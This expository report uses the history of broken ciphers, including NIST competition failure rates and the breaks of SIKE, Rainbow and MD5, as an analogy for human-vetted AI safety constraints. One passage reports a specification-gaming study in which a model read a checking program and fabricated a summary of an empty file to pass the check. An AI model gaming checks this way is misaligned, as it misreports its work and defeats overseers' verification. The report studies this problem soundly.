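# What the history of broken ciphers implies for human-audited AI safety constraints

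## What does it mean for a cipher, or a safety constraint, to be vetted and then broken?

Cryptography is the design of methods that protect information from people trying to read, alter or forge it. The best-known of these methods is the cipher, which uses a secret value (the key) to turn a readable message (the plaintext) into an unreadable one (the ciphertext). Cryptanalysis is the search for ways to defeat such methods. Since the 1970s, much of this work has been public. Designers publish a cipher, experts examine it, and occasionally somebody publishes an attack that the experts had missed. The review and the attack both have dates, so we can ask how long expert approval tends to last.

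The answer also matters for AI safety. Companies that build AI systems write rules for how the systems must behave, and people check those rules for loopholes. Meanwhile, the systems get better at finding whatever scores well under the rules, and may become better at it than the people who checked them for loopholes. Comparing this problem with broken ciphers requires some terms from both fields, starting with cryptography.

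### Published designs and secret keys

A primitive is a basic cryptographic algorithm that larger systems use. Ciphers are primitives, and so are hash functions, which reduce data of any size to a short, fixed-length fingerprint, and signature schemes, which let a reader check who wrote a document. A protocol is a fixed exchange of messages that uses primitives to reach a goal, such as agreeing on a key or proving who is at the other end of a connection. A protocol can fail even when all its primitives are secure. For example, an eavesdropper may be able to log in by resending an old login message, without breaking any cipher.

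In symmetric cryptography, the sender and receiver use the same secret key, so they need a way to share it beforehand. In public-key cryptography, the receiver generates a pair of keys (Keeler and Smyth, *Secrecy and Verifiability*, 2026). Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the private key can decrypt it, and working out the private key from the public one is impractical.

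A cipher should stay secure even if everything about it except the key is public. This rule goes back to the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. His *La cryptographie militaire* (1883) listed six requirements for a military cipher, and the second was that the system should not depend on secrecy and could fall into enemy hands without harm. He wanted to do without secret tables, codebooks and machines. An army has to hand these to many people and may lose a set in any engagement. He also had reason to distrust official confidence in ciphers. He reports that during the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch reached the French war ministry while the official in charge of ciphers was away, and an officer solved it without the key in a few hours.

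*Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023) gives the modern form of the principle, that security must lie only in the choice of keys and designers should treat everything else, including the algorithm, as public knowledge. Claude Shannon shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". The principle also helps in judging the quality of expert review, because reviewers and attackers work from the same document. When someone breaks a published design, leaked design details can't be the explanation, and the attacker has found a flaw that the reviewers missed.

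### Security as a game

A threat model specifies what an attacker can see and do, and what resources they have. The weakest attacker worth considering can only intercept ciphertexts, but designers usually assume a much stronger one. In a chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker can have any message encrypted under the secret key. In a chosen-ciphertext attack, they can also have any ciphertext decrypted except the one under attack. Few real attackers have such access, but designers assume it because, as *Formal Models for Cryptography* explains, a system that withstands a powerful attacker also withstands a weaker one.

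Once the threat model is in place, cryptographers can turn the word "secure" into a test that an attack either passes or fails. They call the test a security game. The basic game for encryption runs as follows:

1. The attacker picks two messages of equal length and gives them to a referee, the challenger.
2. The challenger generates a fresh key, flips a coin, and encrypts one message or the other according to the coin.
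3. The attacker receives the ciphertext, but neither the secret key nor the result of the coin flip.
4. The attacker says which message the challenger encrypted.

Blind guessing wins half the time, so the test is whether an attacker can do better. Boneh and Shoup (2016), in *A Graduate Course in Applied Cryptography*, measure this by the attacker's advantage, which is the difference between how often the attacker answers "the second message" when that is true and how often when it is false. A blind guesser has an advantage of 0, and an attacker who is always right has an advantage of 1. The cipher is secure in this game if every attacker with realistic computing power has an advantage that is zero for all practical purposes. Boneh and Shoup suggest thinking of a number like 2^-100.

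A classroom cipher shifts every letter of the alphabet by the same secret number of places. The attacker submits the messages AA and AB, and the challenger encrypts one of them. The attacker wins every time without learning the key, because the two letters of the ciphertext match if the message was AA and differ if it was AB.

A computer can decide whether an attack wins such a game, without relying on anyone's opinion. *CryptanalysisBench* (Fluri, Shafran and colleagues, 2026) does this for 191 tasks that test whether AI systems can attack real ciphers and other primitives. One program holds the keys, the attack runs in a separate one, and the two can exchange only the queries that the rules allow. For guessing games like the one above, an attack has to win at least 17 of 20 fresh rounds, which would happen by blind guessing about once in a thousand attempts.

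The definition's rigour applies only to attacks that the rules of the game cover. The two messages must have equal length because most ciphers don't try to hide a message's length, so the definition lets length leak. Boneh and Shoup cite work on an online tax-filing service in which the lengths of encrypted messages revealed a good deal about users' private data. An eavesdropper can learn such information from message lengths without winning the game.

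Games also make it possible to prove things about security by reduction, which means showing that any attack on a design could be turned into a solution to a problem that people assume to be hard. In Boneh and Shoup's first example, the attack is a program that recovers whole messages from ciphertexts. Anyone who had this program could use it to win the two-message game by submitting two random messages, running the program on the resulting ciphertext, and checking whether it returns the first message. Like all reductions, the proof is conditional. It shows that nobody can have such a program if nobody can win the two-message game.

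### Security levels, and two kinds of break

Designers state the strength of a primitive as a security level, in bits. At a level of S bits, the best attack should take roughly 2^S basic operations, according to *security strength*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency for cryptography. NIST no longer considers 80 bits enough. Each added bit doubles the attacker's work. The security technologist Bruce Schneier notes in *The Intersection of Encryption and AI* that it adds almost no work for the defender, and that this imbalance is much of the reason ciphers can work at all.

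Suppose the designers of a cipher claim 128 bits of security, and a few years later somebody publishes an attack that takes 2^90 operations. The table compares how long 2^128 operations, the published attack, and an attack that takes 2^40 operations would each run on a laptop that performs a billion operations a second.

| Cost of the attack | Time on one laptop | What it means for a 128-bit claim |
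|---|---|---|
| 2^128 | about 10^22 years | The claim stands |
| 2^90 | about 39 billion years | The claim is false, but no ordinary attacker can use the fact |
| 2^40 | about 18 minutes | The claim is false, and anyone can use the fact |

The 2^90 attack takes about 275 billion times less work than the designers said any attack would need. That makes it a break, which is a published attack that takes less work than the design's stated security claim allows. Cryptographers often call such a break academic or theoretical. The 2^40 attack is a practical break, meaning that someone can run it to completion on real computers.

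The line between the two shifts as hardware improves. Aumasson (2019) reports in *Too Much Crypto* that the world's Bitcoin miners were then finding one block every ten minutes, and that each block took about 2^74 evaluations of a hash function. At that rate, the whole network would perform 2^90 evaluations in about fifteen months, while 2^128 would take hundreds of billions of years. Mining chips compute only that hash function and can't be used to attack a cipher, but the comparison suggests that 2^90 is near the limit of what the world can compute.

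Aumasson uses the word "broken" more narrowly than this report does. He reserves it for attacks that somebody could realistically carry out now or soon, with 2^80 as his example, and calls a cipher with a 2^100 attack "wounded". He borrows the phrase "cryptographic numerology" to describe comparing large exponents without considering the machines and memory the attacks would need. That is sensible advice for someone choosing a cipher to protect a bank. But academic breaks have to count when judging whether the reviewers were right, because the reviewers let a claim of 2^128 stand and the claim was wrong. Practical and academic breaks therefore need separate tallies.

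### What review consists of

A cipher's designers are the first to review it. They try the known attacks and publish the results along with the cipher. As Aumasson remarks, experienced cryptographers know that failing to break their own primitive is, by itself, weak evidence of its security, and that trust takes years to build.

Other people do the rest of the work by attacking the design in public. They have a strong incentive to succeed, since breaking a cipher can make their reputation. NIST has organised much of this work through open competitions that run for several years and narrow the field of candidates each round. The competition that produced the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), now the most widely used cipher, ran from 1997 to 2000. According to Fluri and colleagues, it had fifteen candidates, ten of which were eliminated in the first round.

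Reviewers rarely break a serious design outright, so they attack weakened versions. Most ciphers repeat one scrambling step several times. Each repetition is called a round, and a version with fewer rounds is easier to attack. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds. As of July 2026, according to Fluri and colleagues, the best attacks take about 2^16 operations against five rounds, 2^40 against six and 2^99 against seven. The security margin is the gap between the full design and the strongest weakened version that anyone can attack, which in this case is three rounds.

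Aumasson sees most attacks on reduced-round versions of a cipher, such as a seven-round attack on AES, as reassuring. They show that capable people spent serious time on the cipher and still could not break the full version. A design with no published attacks is more worrying, because quite possibly nobody has tried to break it.

A design that has come through this is vetted, meaning that competent reviewers examined it and found no fatal flaw. The term describes what the reviewers found, so a vetted cipher can later be broken even if its design hasn't changed. It also applies only to the design, not to the programs that implement it. A programming error can expose every message that a sound cipher was protecting, but that is a failure of the program rather than a break of the cipher.

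### Specifications, constraints and optimizers

A safety specification is a statement of what an AI system must or must not do. It may be written as English instructions, a program that checks the system's actions, or logical formulas. A safety constraint is a single requirement within it, such as that the system may not delete a backup without a person's approval. People can vet a specification much as they vet a cipher, by reading it closely and trying to think of ways around it.

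The other side is the optimizer, a process that searches for actions or outputs that score well on some objective. Training is one example, since it repeatedly adjusts a model towards behaviour that earns a higher score. A capable AI agent working through a task is another. If the written objective differs from the intended one in some cases, a good enough search may find actions or outputs that satisfy only the written one, even if the optimizer bears no one ill will.

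Specification gaming means satisfying the letter of a specification while defeating its purpose. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) gives a simple example. The researchers gave AI models a batch of small tasks, each described in its own text file, and told them that a program would loosely check that every task had an answer in the right format. One file, which should have held an article to summarise, was empty. The useful response was to say so. In one run, Claude Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, found the file empty, read the checking program, and then made up a summary. The summary passed the check because it had the right format.

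Every specification leaves something out, and most omissions do no harm. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an omission matters if optimizing the stated criterion can select behaviour that violates the intended requirements. The paper also cautions that the specification isn't to blame for every failure, because a system may have learned the wrong behaviour from a sound rule or carried out the right behaviour badly. A safety constraint is therefore broken, in the sense used here, when an optimizer finds a way to comply with it as written and still bring about what it was meant to prevent, which is a different problem from an AI system disobeying a clear rule.

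### The question

If competent people examine a cipher or a safety constraint and find no fatal flaw, how much can we infer about what a searcher with more time and ability will find?

There are enough cases of ciphers to attempt an answer in numbers. A survival curve plots the share of designs still unbroken against the time since publication, or against the effort that attackers have spent. The hazard is the rate at which attackers break the designs that remain. If 100 ciphers are published in the same year and attackers break 40 of them within two years, the survival curve falls to 60 per cent. If they break 6 of the remaining 60 during the third year, the hazard for that year is 10 per cent.

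How the hazard changes over time matters most. If it stays level, you can infer almost nothing about the eleventh year from ten years without a break. If it falls, a cipher that has lasted ten years is more likely to hold than a new one, and the early reviewers probably found most of its flaws. But the hazard can also fall because attackers lost interest and moved on to something else.

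## How often, and how soon, are published ciphers broken?

Since 2016 NIST has run a competition for public-key encryption and signature schemes designed to withstand quantum computers (post-quantum cryptography). On 21 December 2017 it posted 69 submissions from 260 people. By the end of that month, outsiders had attacked eight of them (Bernstein and Lange, *Crypto horror stories*, 2020).

Reliable estimates of failure rates are rare in cryptography, because people remember the famous failures and forget how many designs there were. The 69 submissions avoid this problem because they were published on the same day, had to meet the same minimum security level, and were all listed before anyone knew which would fail.

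### Counting the broken designs

In *Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, Bernstein (2023) identified which of the 69 submissions had been broken by 1 November 2023. NIST had required every submission to be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key is by brute force (trying keys until one works). It estimated that this search takes about 2^143 elementary logic operations. The exponent is higher than 128 because testing one key takes tens of thousands of operations. Bernstein counted a design as broken if published work showed that its smallest proposed version was easier to break than NIST allowed.

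Bernstein judged the designs as submitted in 2017. He did not count attacks on later revisions or programming errors in the accompanying software. Where the literature left room for doubt, he counted the design as safe. For example, the designers of Kyber, which NIST later chose as a standard, estimated that an attack on its smallest version would take between 2^135 and 2^165 operations. The low end of that range is below NIST's floor, but Bernstein still recorded Kyber as unbroken. He recorded EMBLEM as broken because even a generous estimate of the work an attack would take left it 7 bits short.

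| Group of designs | Number | Broken by November 2023 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 69 | 33 | 48% |
| Still unbroken when the first round ended in January 2019 | 48 | 12 | 25% |
| The part of those 48 that NIST kept for the second round | 28 | 10 | 36% |
| The part of those 48 that NIST dropped | 20 | 2 | 10% |

The 48 per cent mostly reflects how reliable designers' own checks are. The 25 per cent is more useful for judging expert review, because those 48 designs had already been through thirteen months of public attack without a known break. A quarter of them were broken in the next five years.

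Most of the breaks were practical. For 20 of the 33 designs, Bernstein lists an attack that somebody demonstrated or that runs about as fast as ordinary decryption. The attack on one design, CFPKM, ran faster than the designers' own software. Attacks on three more designs are estimated to take between 2^35 and 2^43 operations, which a laptop could finish in a few hours at most. The estimates for the other ten run from 2^64 to 2^121 operations, so most of those attacks are impractical.

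### Did NIST pick the weaker designs?

Bernstein tested these rates against the optimistic assumption that each design has a 90 per cent chance of being secure. If that were true, 12 or more failures among 48 designs would happen about once in 450 tries, and 10 or more among 28 about once in 4,000, so bad luck is a poor explanation for the overall failure rate.

The designs NIST kept did worse than the ones it dropped. Of the 48 surviving designs, NIST kept 28, including 10 of the 12 that later failed but only 18 of the 36 that didn't. Bernstein calculates that picking 28 at random would have had less than a 1 per cent chance of doing this badly, whatever the underlying failure rate.

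That figure probably overstates the case. His calculation requires both at least 10 failures among the 28 picks and at most 12 among all 48 designs. The second requirement makes the event rarer but is not evidence about NIST's choices. If we take the 12 failures as given, a blind draw of 28 would include 10 or more of them about 4 per cent of the time.

Both calculations also treat the breaks as independent, but Bernstein points out that they weren't. One paper broke four of NIST's picks, all based on the same family of error-correcting codes. Another broke the related designs LEDAkem and LEDApkc. If each group counts as a single design, there are 6 failures among 24 picks and 2 among the 20 designs that NIST dropped. Random selection would produce a gap at least that large almost one time in five.

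If the gap is real, it may be because NIST favoured fast designs and fast designs tend to be weaker. *Cryptographic competitions* (Bernstein, 2024) describes a precedent in the AES competition. NIST judged that Serpent, the runner-up, had a "high" security margin and that Rijndael had an "adequate" one. It chose Rijndael, and its only complaints about Serpent concerned performance. Rijndael is now AES and has not been broken, so the preference did no visible harm in that case.

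The other explanation is that attackers concentrate on whatever NIST selects. For example, one team found an attack that applied to three related signature schemes, but calculated in detail the resources it would need only for GeMSS, the one NIST had kept. If this explains the whole gap, some of the dropped designs have flaws that nobody has looked for.

One such flaw turned up in July 2026. Fluri and colleagues report that an AI model recovered the secret key of KINDI, an encryption scheme that NIST had dropped and that Bernstein had counted as unbroken. The attack works on the full-strength design and defeats a security property that the designers claimed to have proved. It raises the number of dropped designs counted as broken from 2 of 20 to 3 of 20. Bernstein had noted that six more failures among them would reverse the comparison. The data so far give no sign that selection by NIST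 made a design safer, and they're too thin to show that it made one less safe.

### Other competitions

Post-quantum cryptography is a young field, so its failure rate might be unusually high. CryptanalysisBench (Fluri and colleagues) allows a rough comparison because it sorts 183 candidates from four NIST competitions by whether a practical attack was already known.

| Competition and year of submission | Candidates counted | Known practical breaks | Share |
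|---|---|---|---|
| AES (block ciphers), 1998 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| SHA-3 (hash functions), 2008 | 50 | 11 | 22% |
| Post-quantum, 2017 | 63 | 18 | 29% |
| Lightweight (ciphers for small devices), 2019 | 55 | 18 | 33% |
| Total | 183 | 47 | 26% |

The list omits every winner except AES. This hardly affects the total, since the four competitions had only eight more entries than the list. The count of broken designs has errors in both directions. It excludes four designs with practical attacks that were too slow for the benchmark, as well as LUOV and NTS-KEM, for which Bernstein lists working attacks. It includes LOTUS and Odd Manhattan, although he found the fault in their software, not their design. About a quarter is still a fair summary, and the rate for post-quantum designs is not unusual.

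Fluri and colleagues report zero breaks for AES because they include only practical ones, and the breaks of AES candidates were academic. According to Bernstein's 2024 paper, attackers publicly broke 5 of the 15 candidates within twelve months. According to a *Dr. Dobb's Journal* article reposted in the mailing-list thread *Best AES candidate broken*, attackers had broken three by December 1998, two before the first AES conference and one during it.

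Bernstein uses the five AES breaks to estimate that a new design has about a one in three chance of being publicly broken in its first year. He warns that the estimate rests on only fifteen designs and needs much more data. In his later count of the post-quantum competition, 21 of the 69 designs (30 per cent) were broken in the first thirteen months. Two decades of progress in cryptography seem to have made little difference to how often new designs are flawed.

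Some kinds of design have done far worse. A website also called *Cryptographic competitions* lists seven protocols in the HB family, meant to let very cheap devices prove their identity. Attackers broke each one within a year of its proposal.

Competition winners have done better, though not perfectly. The European eSTREAM project spent three years choosing eight stream ciphers from 34 submissions, then removed one, F-FCSR, five months later because somebody had broken it. The CAESAR competition chose six ciphers in 2019, and nearly five years later its organiser, Bernstein, reported no public problems with any of them.

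### From failure rates to lifetimes

It's harder to say how long a design typically lasts, because so many haven't failed yet. When Bernstein stopped counting, 36 of the 69 post-quantum designs were unbroken, so we know only that their lifetimes exceed 5.9 years. Statisticians call such observations censored. Medical researchers face the same difficulty when a trial ends while some patients are still alive.

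More than half of the 69 designs were still unbroken after almost six years. Ignoring the censored designs would make it seem that a design typically lasts about a year, because 21 of the 33 designs that were broken were broken in the first thirteen months.

A survival curve avoids this mistake, because every design counts for as long as we know it stood. Since all 69 designs started on the same day, the curve is just the share still unbroken at each date. The hazard over any period follows from the number of designs standing at its start and end:

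hazard = ln(number at start ÷ number at end) ÷ length of the period in years

The logarithm accounts for the pool shrinking during the period. In the table below, the later breaks are dated by when the attack paper appeared.

| Date | Years since publication | Still unbroken | Hazard since the previous row, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2017 | 0 | 69 | |
| January 2019 | 1.1 | 48 | 0.33 |
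| December 2020 | 3.0 | 38 | 0.12 |
| November 2023 | 5.9 | 36 | 0.02 |

A hazard of 0.33 means that attackers would break about 28 of every 100 standing designs in a year. Over the whole period from January 2019 to November 2023, the hazard was 0.06, or about 6 in every 100.

The decline was less smooth than the table suggests. All ten breaks in the third row date from 2020, and they came from only five papers. The last row contains two breaks, of Rainbow and SIKE, both in 2022. But attackers still made progress in 2019. Bernstein and Lange's looser count, which included any attack showing a design to be weaker than its designers had claimed, rose from 22 to 30 that year.

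These figures also show what someone gains by waiting before choosing a design. Write p(M) for the share of designs that attackers publicly break within M months, and p(∞) for the share that they will ever break. Bernstein shows that if you wait 36 months and pick at random from the designs still standing, the chance of having picked a breakable one is

(p(∞) − p(36)) ÷ (1 − p(36))

He illustrates the formula with invented numbers that give a risk of just over 1 per cent. The risk for the post-quantum designs is higher. Of the 38 that were unbroken after three years, at least three have been broken since, if we include KINDI. That is a risk of at least about 8 per cent, and further attacks can only raise it.

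### Why the hazard falls

One reason is that the weakest designs are usually broken first. In a hypothetical set of 100 new ciphers, 50 are fragile and 50 are sturdy. Each year, attackers break half of the remaining fragile ones and 2 per cent of the remaining sturdy ones. In the first year, 26 of the 100 are broken. By the start of the sixth year, about 47 ciphers survive, fewer than two of them fragile, and the hazard for that year is under 4 per cent. No cipher has become stronger, but nearly all the survivors are sturdy, so in this example five years without a break is good evidence that a cipher is sturdy.

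The second reason is that attackers lose interest, and in that case survival is much weaker evidence of security. A competition gives people a reason to attack every candidate, but they have much less reason to attack a design once NIST drops it. KINDI, for example, went unbroken for eight and a half years, but few people had much reason to look at it for most of that time.

Comparing the designs that NIST kept with those it dropped gives some idea of how much each cause contributes. Attackers had good reason to keep studying the 28 that NIST kept, at least until it narrowed the list again in 2020. Between January 2019 and November 2023, the hazard was about 0.09 a year for those 28 and 0.02 for the 20 that NIST dropped. So even among designs that people were still trying to break, the hazard fell by roughly 70 per cent, from 0.33 to 0.09. Loss of interest can't easily account for that part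 of the decline, but it may well account for much of the gap between 0.09 and 0.02.

Separating the causes properly would require plotting breaks against the hours that skilled people spent attacking each design, but nobody has recorded those hours. Bernstein suggests studying how cryptanalysts divide their time, and how the time they spend on a design affects their chance of missing an attack.

### Designs that lasted for years

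Even when the hazard is low, it isn't zero, and some designs have fallen after a long time in the open.

| Design | What it is | Published | First public break | Years standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | Hash function | 1992 | 2004 | 12 |
| SIDH, the basis of SIKE | Key exchange | 2011 | 2022 | 11 |
| SHA-1 | Hash function | 1995 | 2005 | 10 |
| KINDI | Public-key encryption | 2017 | 2026 | 8 |
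| SpoC | Lightweight cipher | 2019 | 2026 | 7 |

The table includes only designs that failed, so we can't use it to estimate how common late failures are. It shows that ten years without a break doesn't guarantee security. SIKE's supporters had advertised it as "a decade unscathed", and NIST kept it in the competition for a fourth round only weeks before two teams broke it.

The cases differ in how much warning there was. In the 1990s, cryptanalysts said they expected someone to find collisions in MD5, meaning two inputs with the same fingerprint. Twelve years passed between the first academic break of SHA-1 and the first actual collision. The first known attack on the full SpoC design was already practical. Fluri and colleagues report that two AI models independently found the same attack, which recovers the key with only two queries.

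### Biases in the record

All these dates are when an attack was published, and somebody may have found it years earlier. There is good evidence that this happened with MD5. In 2012 researchers announced that malware called Flame had been exploiting MD5 collisions since at least 2010. According to Bernstein, its makers had used an unpublished variant of the technique. Analysts thought it reasonable to assume that the work behind it was older than the closest public method. A published lifetime is therefore an upper limit on how long a design was safe, and the real figure may be much shorter.

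Published counts also leave out flaws that nobody has found yet, so the share of broken designs in any pool is a minimum. Bernstein repeatedly cautions that the true failure rates could be much higher than his figures. Only a limited number of people are able and willing to do public cryptanalysis, and each competition gives them dozens of new designs to study at once. Less prominent designs get far less attention than the AES finalists did, and even the finalists may have had less than their reputation suggests. NIST allowed nine months for final comments on the five of them, and a group of European cryptographers complained at the time that the effort had been "very limited" compared with the 17 person-years that IBM spent on DES, the previous American standard.

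Bernstein had designs in the post-quantum competition and has persistently criticized how NIST ran it, which could bias his analysis. But he published his data and scripts with the results, and he compared his list of first-round breaks with someone else's and explained every difference. He also counted doubtful cases as safe, which works against his conclusion.

The failure rates look too high partly because anyone can enter an open competition, and some entrants have little experience of cryptanalysis. Their weak entries, many of which are broken within days or weeks, inflate the overall figure of 33 in 69. They have much less effect on the 12 failures among the 48 designs that survived the first round. Those 12 include SIKE and Rainbow, which came from experienced cryptographers, and NIST's own experts kept ten of the 12 after examining the field.

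## What did the attackers find that the designers had missed?

In 2022 outsiders broke Rainbow and SIKE, which had both been in NIST's competition for more than four years. Attackers who succeed where reviewers failed may have spent more hours on the design, had faster computers, known some mathematics that the reviewers didn't, or had a new idea. Longer review should help against attackers whose advantage is time, but it may do little against someone who knows a theorem that no reviewer does.

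| What the attackers added | Case | Published | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics from outside cryptography | SIKE and the underlying protocol, SIDH | 2011 | 2022 |
| Better use of known tools | Rainbow | 2005 | 2022 |
| A new general technique | MD5 and SHA-1 | 1992 and 1995 | 2004 and 2005 |
| Many small improvements | Lattice encryption in dimension 256 | 2010 | Gradually |

### SIKE and its extra points

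SIKE lets two people agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper sees everything they send. Its core is SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) describes SIDH as a pair of secret walks through a huge network. Each location is an elliptic curve, a curve with a rule for adding its points together. Each link is an isogeny, a map between curves that preserves this addition. The network in the smallest version of SIKE has about 10^129 locations, and even a short random walk ends at one that looks completely random.

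1. Alice and Bob start at the same public curve. Each takes a secret walk and publishes the curve where it ended.
2. Alice repeats her walk starting from Bob's curve, and Bob repeats his starting from Alice's.
3. They arrive at the same curve, which becomes their shared key.

The difficulty is in step 2. Alice's directions refer to points on the original curve, and Bob's curve has different points. So Bob also publishes where his walk sent two agreed points, and Alice uses this to translate her directions. Alice publishes the equivalent points for Bob, and the eavesdropper sees both pairs.

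Most of the cryptanalysis listed on SIKE's website ignored the points and dealt only with finding a route between two curves, according to Kutas and Petit (2022) in *Torsion point attacks on 'SIDH-like' cryptosystems*. They noted that SIKE could be insecure even if that problem was hard, because an eavesdropper also has the points, but they found that no known attack of this kind affected SIKE. Their survey appeared on 4 July 2022. NIST advanced SIKE to the fourth round the next day, according to Castryck and Decru (2023) in *An Efficient Key Recovery Attack on SIDH*. News of Castryck and Decru's attack reached NIST's public mailing list on 30 July.

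### How a 1997 theorem broke it

Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, found that they could exploit the extra points using a theorem Ernst Kani had published in 1997. The theorem concerns abelian surfaces, which are two-dimensional relatives of elliptic curves. Some of these surfaces are just two elliptic curves put together. By the counts in the slides *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH* (Sutherland, 2022), these make up about one in 10^129 of the relevant surfaces for the smallest version of SIKE.

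The surfaces form a network of their own. A walk that starts at a pair of curves will almost never reach another pair by accident, and Kani had worked out the exact conditions under which it does. Bob's published points allow an attacker to plan a walk that meets those conditions if a guess about part of Bob's key is correct:

1. Guess the first digit or two of Bob's key, written in base 3.
2. Use the guess, Bob's public curve and his two published points to plan a walk through the surfaces.
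3. Take the walk. If it ends at a pair of curves, keep the guess. Otherwise try another.
4. Repeat for the next digits until the key is complete.

In the smallest version, Bob's key has 137 digits, so there are about 2^217 possible keys. But an attacker who can check one or two digits at a time needs only about 300 walks, according to Sutherland's formula. A combination lock would have the same weakness if it clicked whenever a single digit was right. The method assumes, without proof, that wrong guesses almost never pass the test, but in practice it recovers the keys.

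*Key recovery attack on SIDH* (Doge Protocol, 2022), the mailing-list post that spread the news, quoted running times on one processor core of 62 minutes against the smallest version of SIKE and 20 hours 37 minutes against the largest. A year earlier, *The Case for SIKE*, by SIKE team member Costello, had estimated that the best known attack using an ordinary computer would take 2^117 operations against the smallest version and 2^235 against the largest, even for an attacker with an implausibly large memory. By those estimates, moving from the smallest version to the largest should have multiplied the attacker's work by 2^118, but the new attack took only about 20 times as long.

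The attackers found what the designers had missed mainly because they had different expertise. Decru had been trying to build on SIDH, and when that failed he wondered whether his approach might work as an attack. After he and Castryck came across Kani's paper, the attack took them one or two days, Castryck told Quanta Magazine. In *Kani for Beginners*, Galbraith shows that the arrangement of four curves at the centre of Kani's theorem is the same one that Alice and Bob produce when they run SIDH. But few people could have noticed this. In a news article that StatNano (2022) reposted, the cryptographer Jonathan Katz said he suspected that fewer than 50 people in the world understood both the mathematics and the cryptography.

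The attackers succeeded because they found a new method, and faster computers had almost nothing to do with it. An attack that took an hour on one core in 2022 would have been practical in 2011 if anyone had known how to do it.

### Why SIKE's supporters were confident

Costello, who admitted to a "strong partisan bias", gave SIKE's record as his main reason for trusting it. Attacks on most of the hard problems in public-key cryptography improved within the first ten years. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed their problem in 1976, and three years later Leonard Adleman published a much faster attack. The designers of NTRU, an encryption scheme from 1996, had to enlarge their keys before their paper was in print. But nobody had improved the best attack on SIDH. Costello argued for judging a problem by how long attackers have gone without making progress rather than by its age.

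By that measure SIDH had the best record of the group, but it was the one that broke. The others were still unbroken in 2022, with larger keys. A handful of cases can't show that a spotless record is a bad sign, but this one was much weaker evidence of security than it seemed, because it was mainly the record of a related problem, finding a route between two curves. Castryck and Decru broke SIDH without solving that problem. *Supersingular Isogeny Key Encapsulation* (Jao, Azarderakhsh and colleagues, 2022) stresses that their attack doesn't affect related designs such as CSIDH and SQIsign, which aren't based on SIDH.

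Costello also had a repair ready in case attackers learned to use the extra points. Alice could start from a secret curve, which would enlarge her public key by at most about 50%. The original attack relied on special properties of SIKE's starting curve, so the repair looked plausible for a few days. Jao warned on the mailing list that the attack might not need those properties. On 10 August, eleven days after the news broke, the cryptographer Chris Peikert reported a two-page paper that claimed to break the repaired version. The SIKE team later concluded that no known variant was both secure and about as efficient as the original. They resubmitted their design to NIST and, in a note at the front, told people not to use it.

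Other researchers had tried to exploit the structure of SIKE and failed, which Costello took as further evidence in its favour. Chloe Martindale and Lorenz Panny had written up a series of unsuccessful attacks and judged it "extremely unlikely" that one promising method could work against SIKE. Martindale later co-wrote one of the papers that extended Castryck and Decru's break. There were also cash prizes, including $50,000 for breaking a deliberately small version. Sutherland's slides describe breaking that version in under five minutes with the new attack.

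People had been worried about the extra points for years. In 2016 four researchers showed that an attacker who sends Alice altered points can learn her key one bit at a time if she keeps reusing it. SIKE blocked this with a standard defence. In 2017 Petit's *Faster Algorithms for Isogeny Problems using Torsion Point Images* showed how an attacker who only eavesdrops could use the points, which the best earlier attacks of that kind had not done. His method worked only if one person's secret walk was much longer than the other's, and in SIKE the two are about equal. *Improved torsion point attacks on SIDH variants* (2020) extended it to more cases, but not to SIKE. NIST's *Third Round Status Report* (July 2022) mentions these attacks and finds that they had "no impact on SIKE itself".

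### Rainbow and a smaller set of equations

Rainbow is a signature scheme from 2005. Its public key is a list of quadratic equations, and a signature is a set of values that solves them for a particular document. Such equations are hard to solve in general, but these have a hidden structure that the signer knows and uses to solve them.

Ward Beullens of IBM published his attack in February 2022, according to SoS-VO's *Post-quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out by Single-Core PC and 1 Hour*. It recovered the secret key of the smallest version from the second round of NIST's competition in about 53 hours on a laptop. That version has 64 equations in 96 unknowns. Part of the secret is a collection of special inputs at which every equation gives zero, and the attack searches for one of them:

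1. Pick an input at random. Together with the public equations, it gives 64 linear conditions.
2. Assume that one of the special inputs satisfies all 64 conditions, which happens about one time in 16.
3. Use the conditions to eliminate 64 of the unknowns. This leaves 64 quadratic equations in only 32 unknowns.
4. Solve them with standard algorithms. If there is no solution, go back to step 1.

From one special input, an attacker can quickly work out the rest of the key.

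The designers knew about the algorithms in step 4. They had estimated how much computation every known attack on Rainbow would take and chosen key sizes to withstand all of them. But those estimates didn't allow for someone finding a quick way to shrink the problem first.

Beullens needed no mathematics from outside the field, and faster computers made little difference. A laptop from 2005 might have needed weeks or months to run the attack, but Rainbow went unbroken for seventeen years. He contributed a better way of looking at the problem. He had already published a simpler description of Rainbow's secret structure, along with attacks that Costello described in 2021 as "a significant blow". The line between a new idea and a better use of old tools therefore isn't sharp, but any specialist in this kind of cryptography had the knowledge to find the attack.

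### MD5, SHA-1 and years of warnings

Anyone can find a collision in a hash function by trying enough inputs. For SHA-1 this takes about 2^80 attempts, and for MD5 about 2^64. Ronald Rivest, who designed MD5 as a stronger version of his earlier MD4, conjectured that nobody could find a collision in MD5 with fewer attempts, but doubts about this began a year after MD5 was published.

| Date | Result |
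|---|---|
| 1993 | Bert den Boer and Antoon Bosselaers find a collision in MD5's core function, but only by using two different starting values |
| 1996 | Hans Dobbertin finds one using a single starting value, though not the one that MD5 uses |
| 1998 | Florent Chabaud and Antoine Joux describe an attack costing about 2^61 on SHA-0, a nearly identical predecessor of SHA-1 |
| August 2004 | Xiaoyun Wang and colleagues present collisions in the full MD5 |
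| February 2005 | Wang, Yiqun Lisa Yin and Hongbo Yu announce an attack on the full SHA-1 costing about 2^69 |
| 2015 | Marc Stevens, Pierre Karpman and Thomas Peyrin find a collision in SHA-1's core function, using starting values of their own choice |
| 2017 | Researchers produce the first collision in the full SHA-1, at a cost of about 2^63 |

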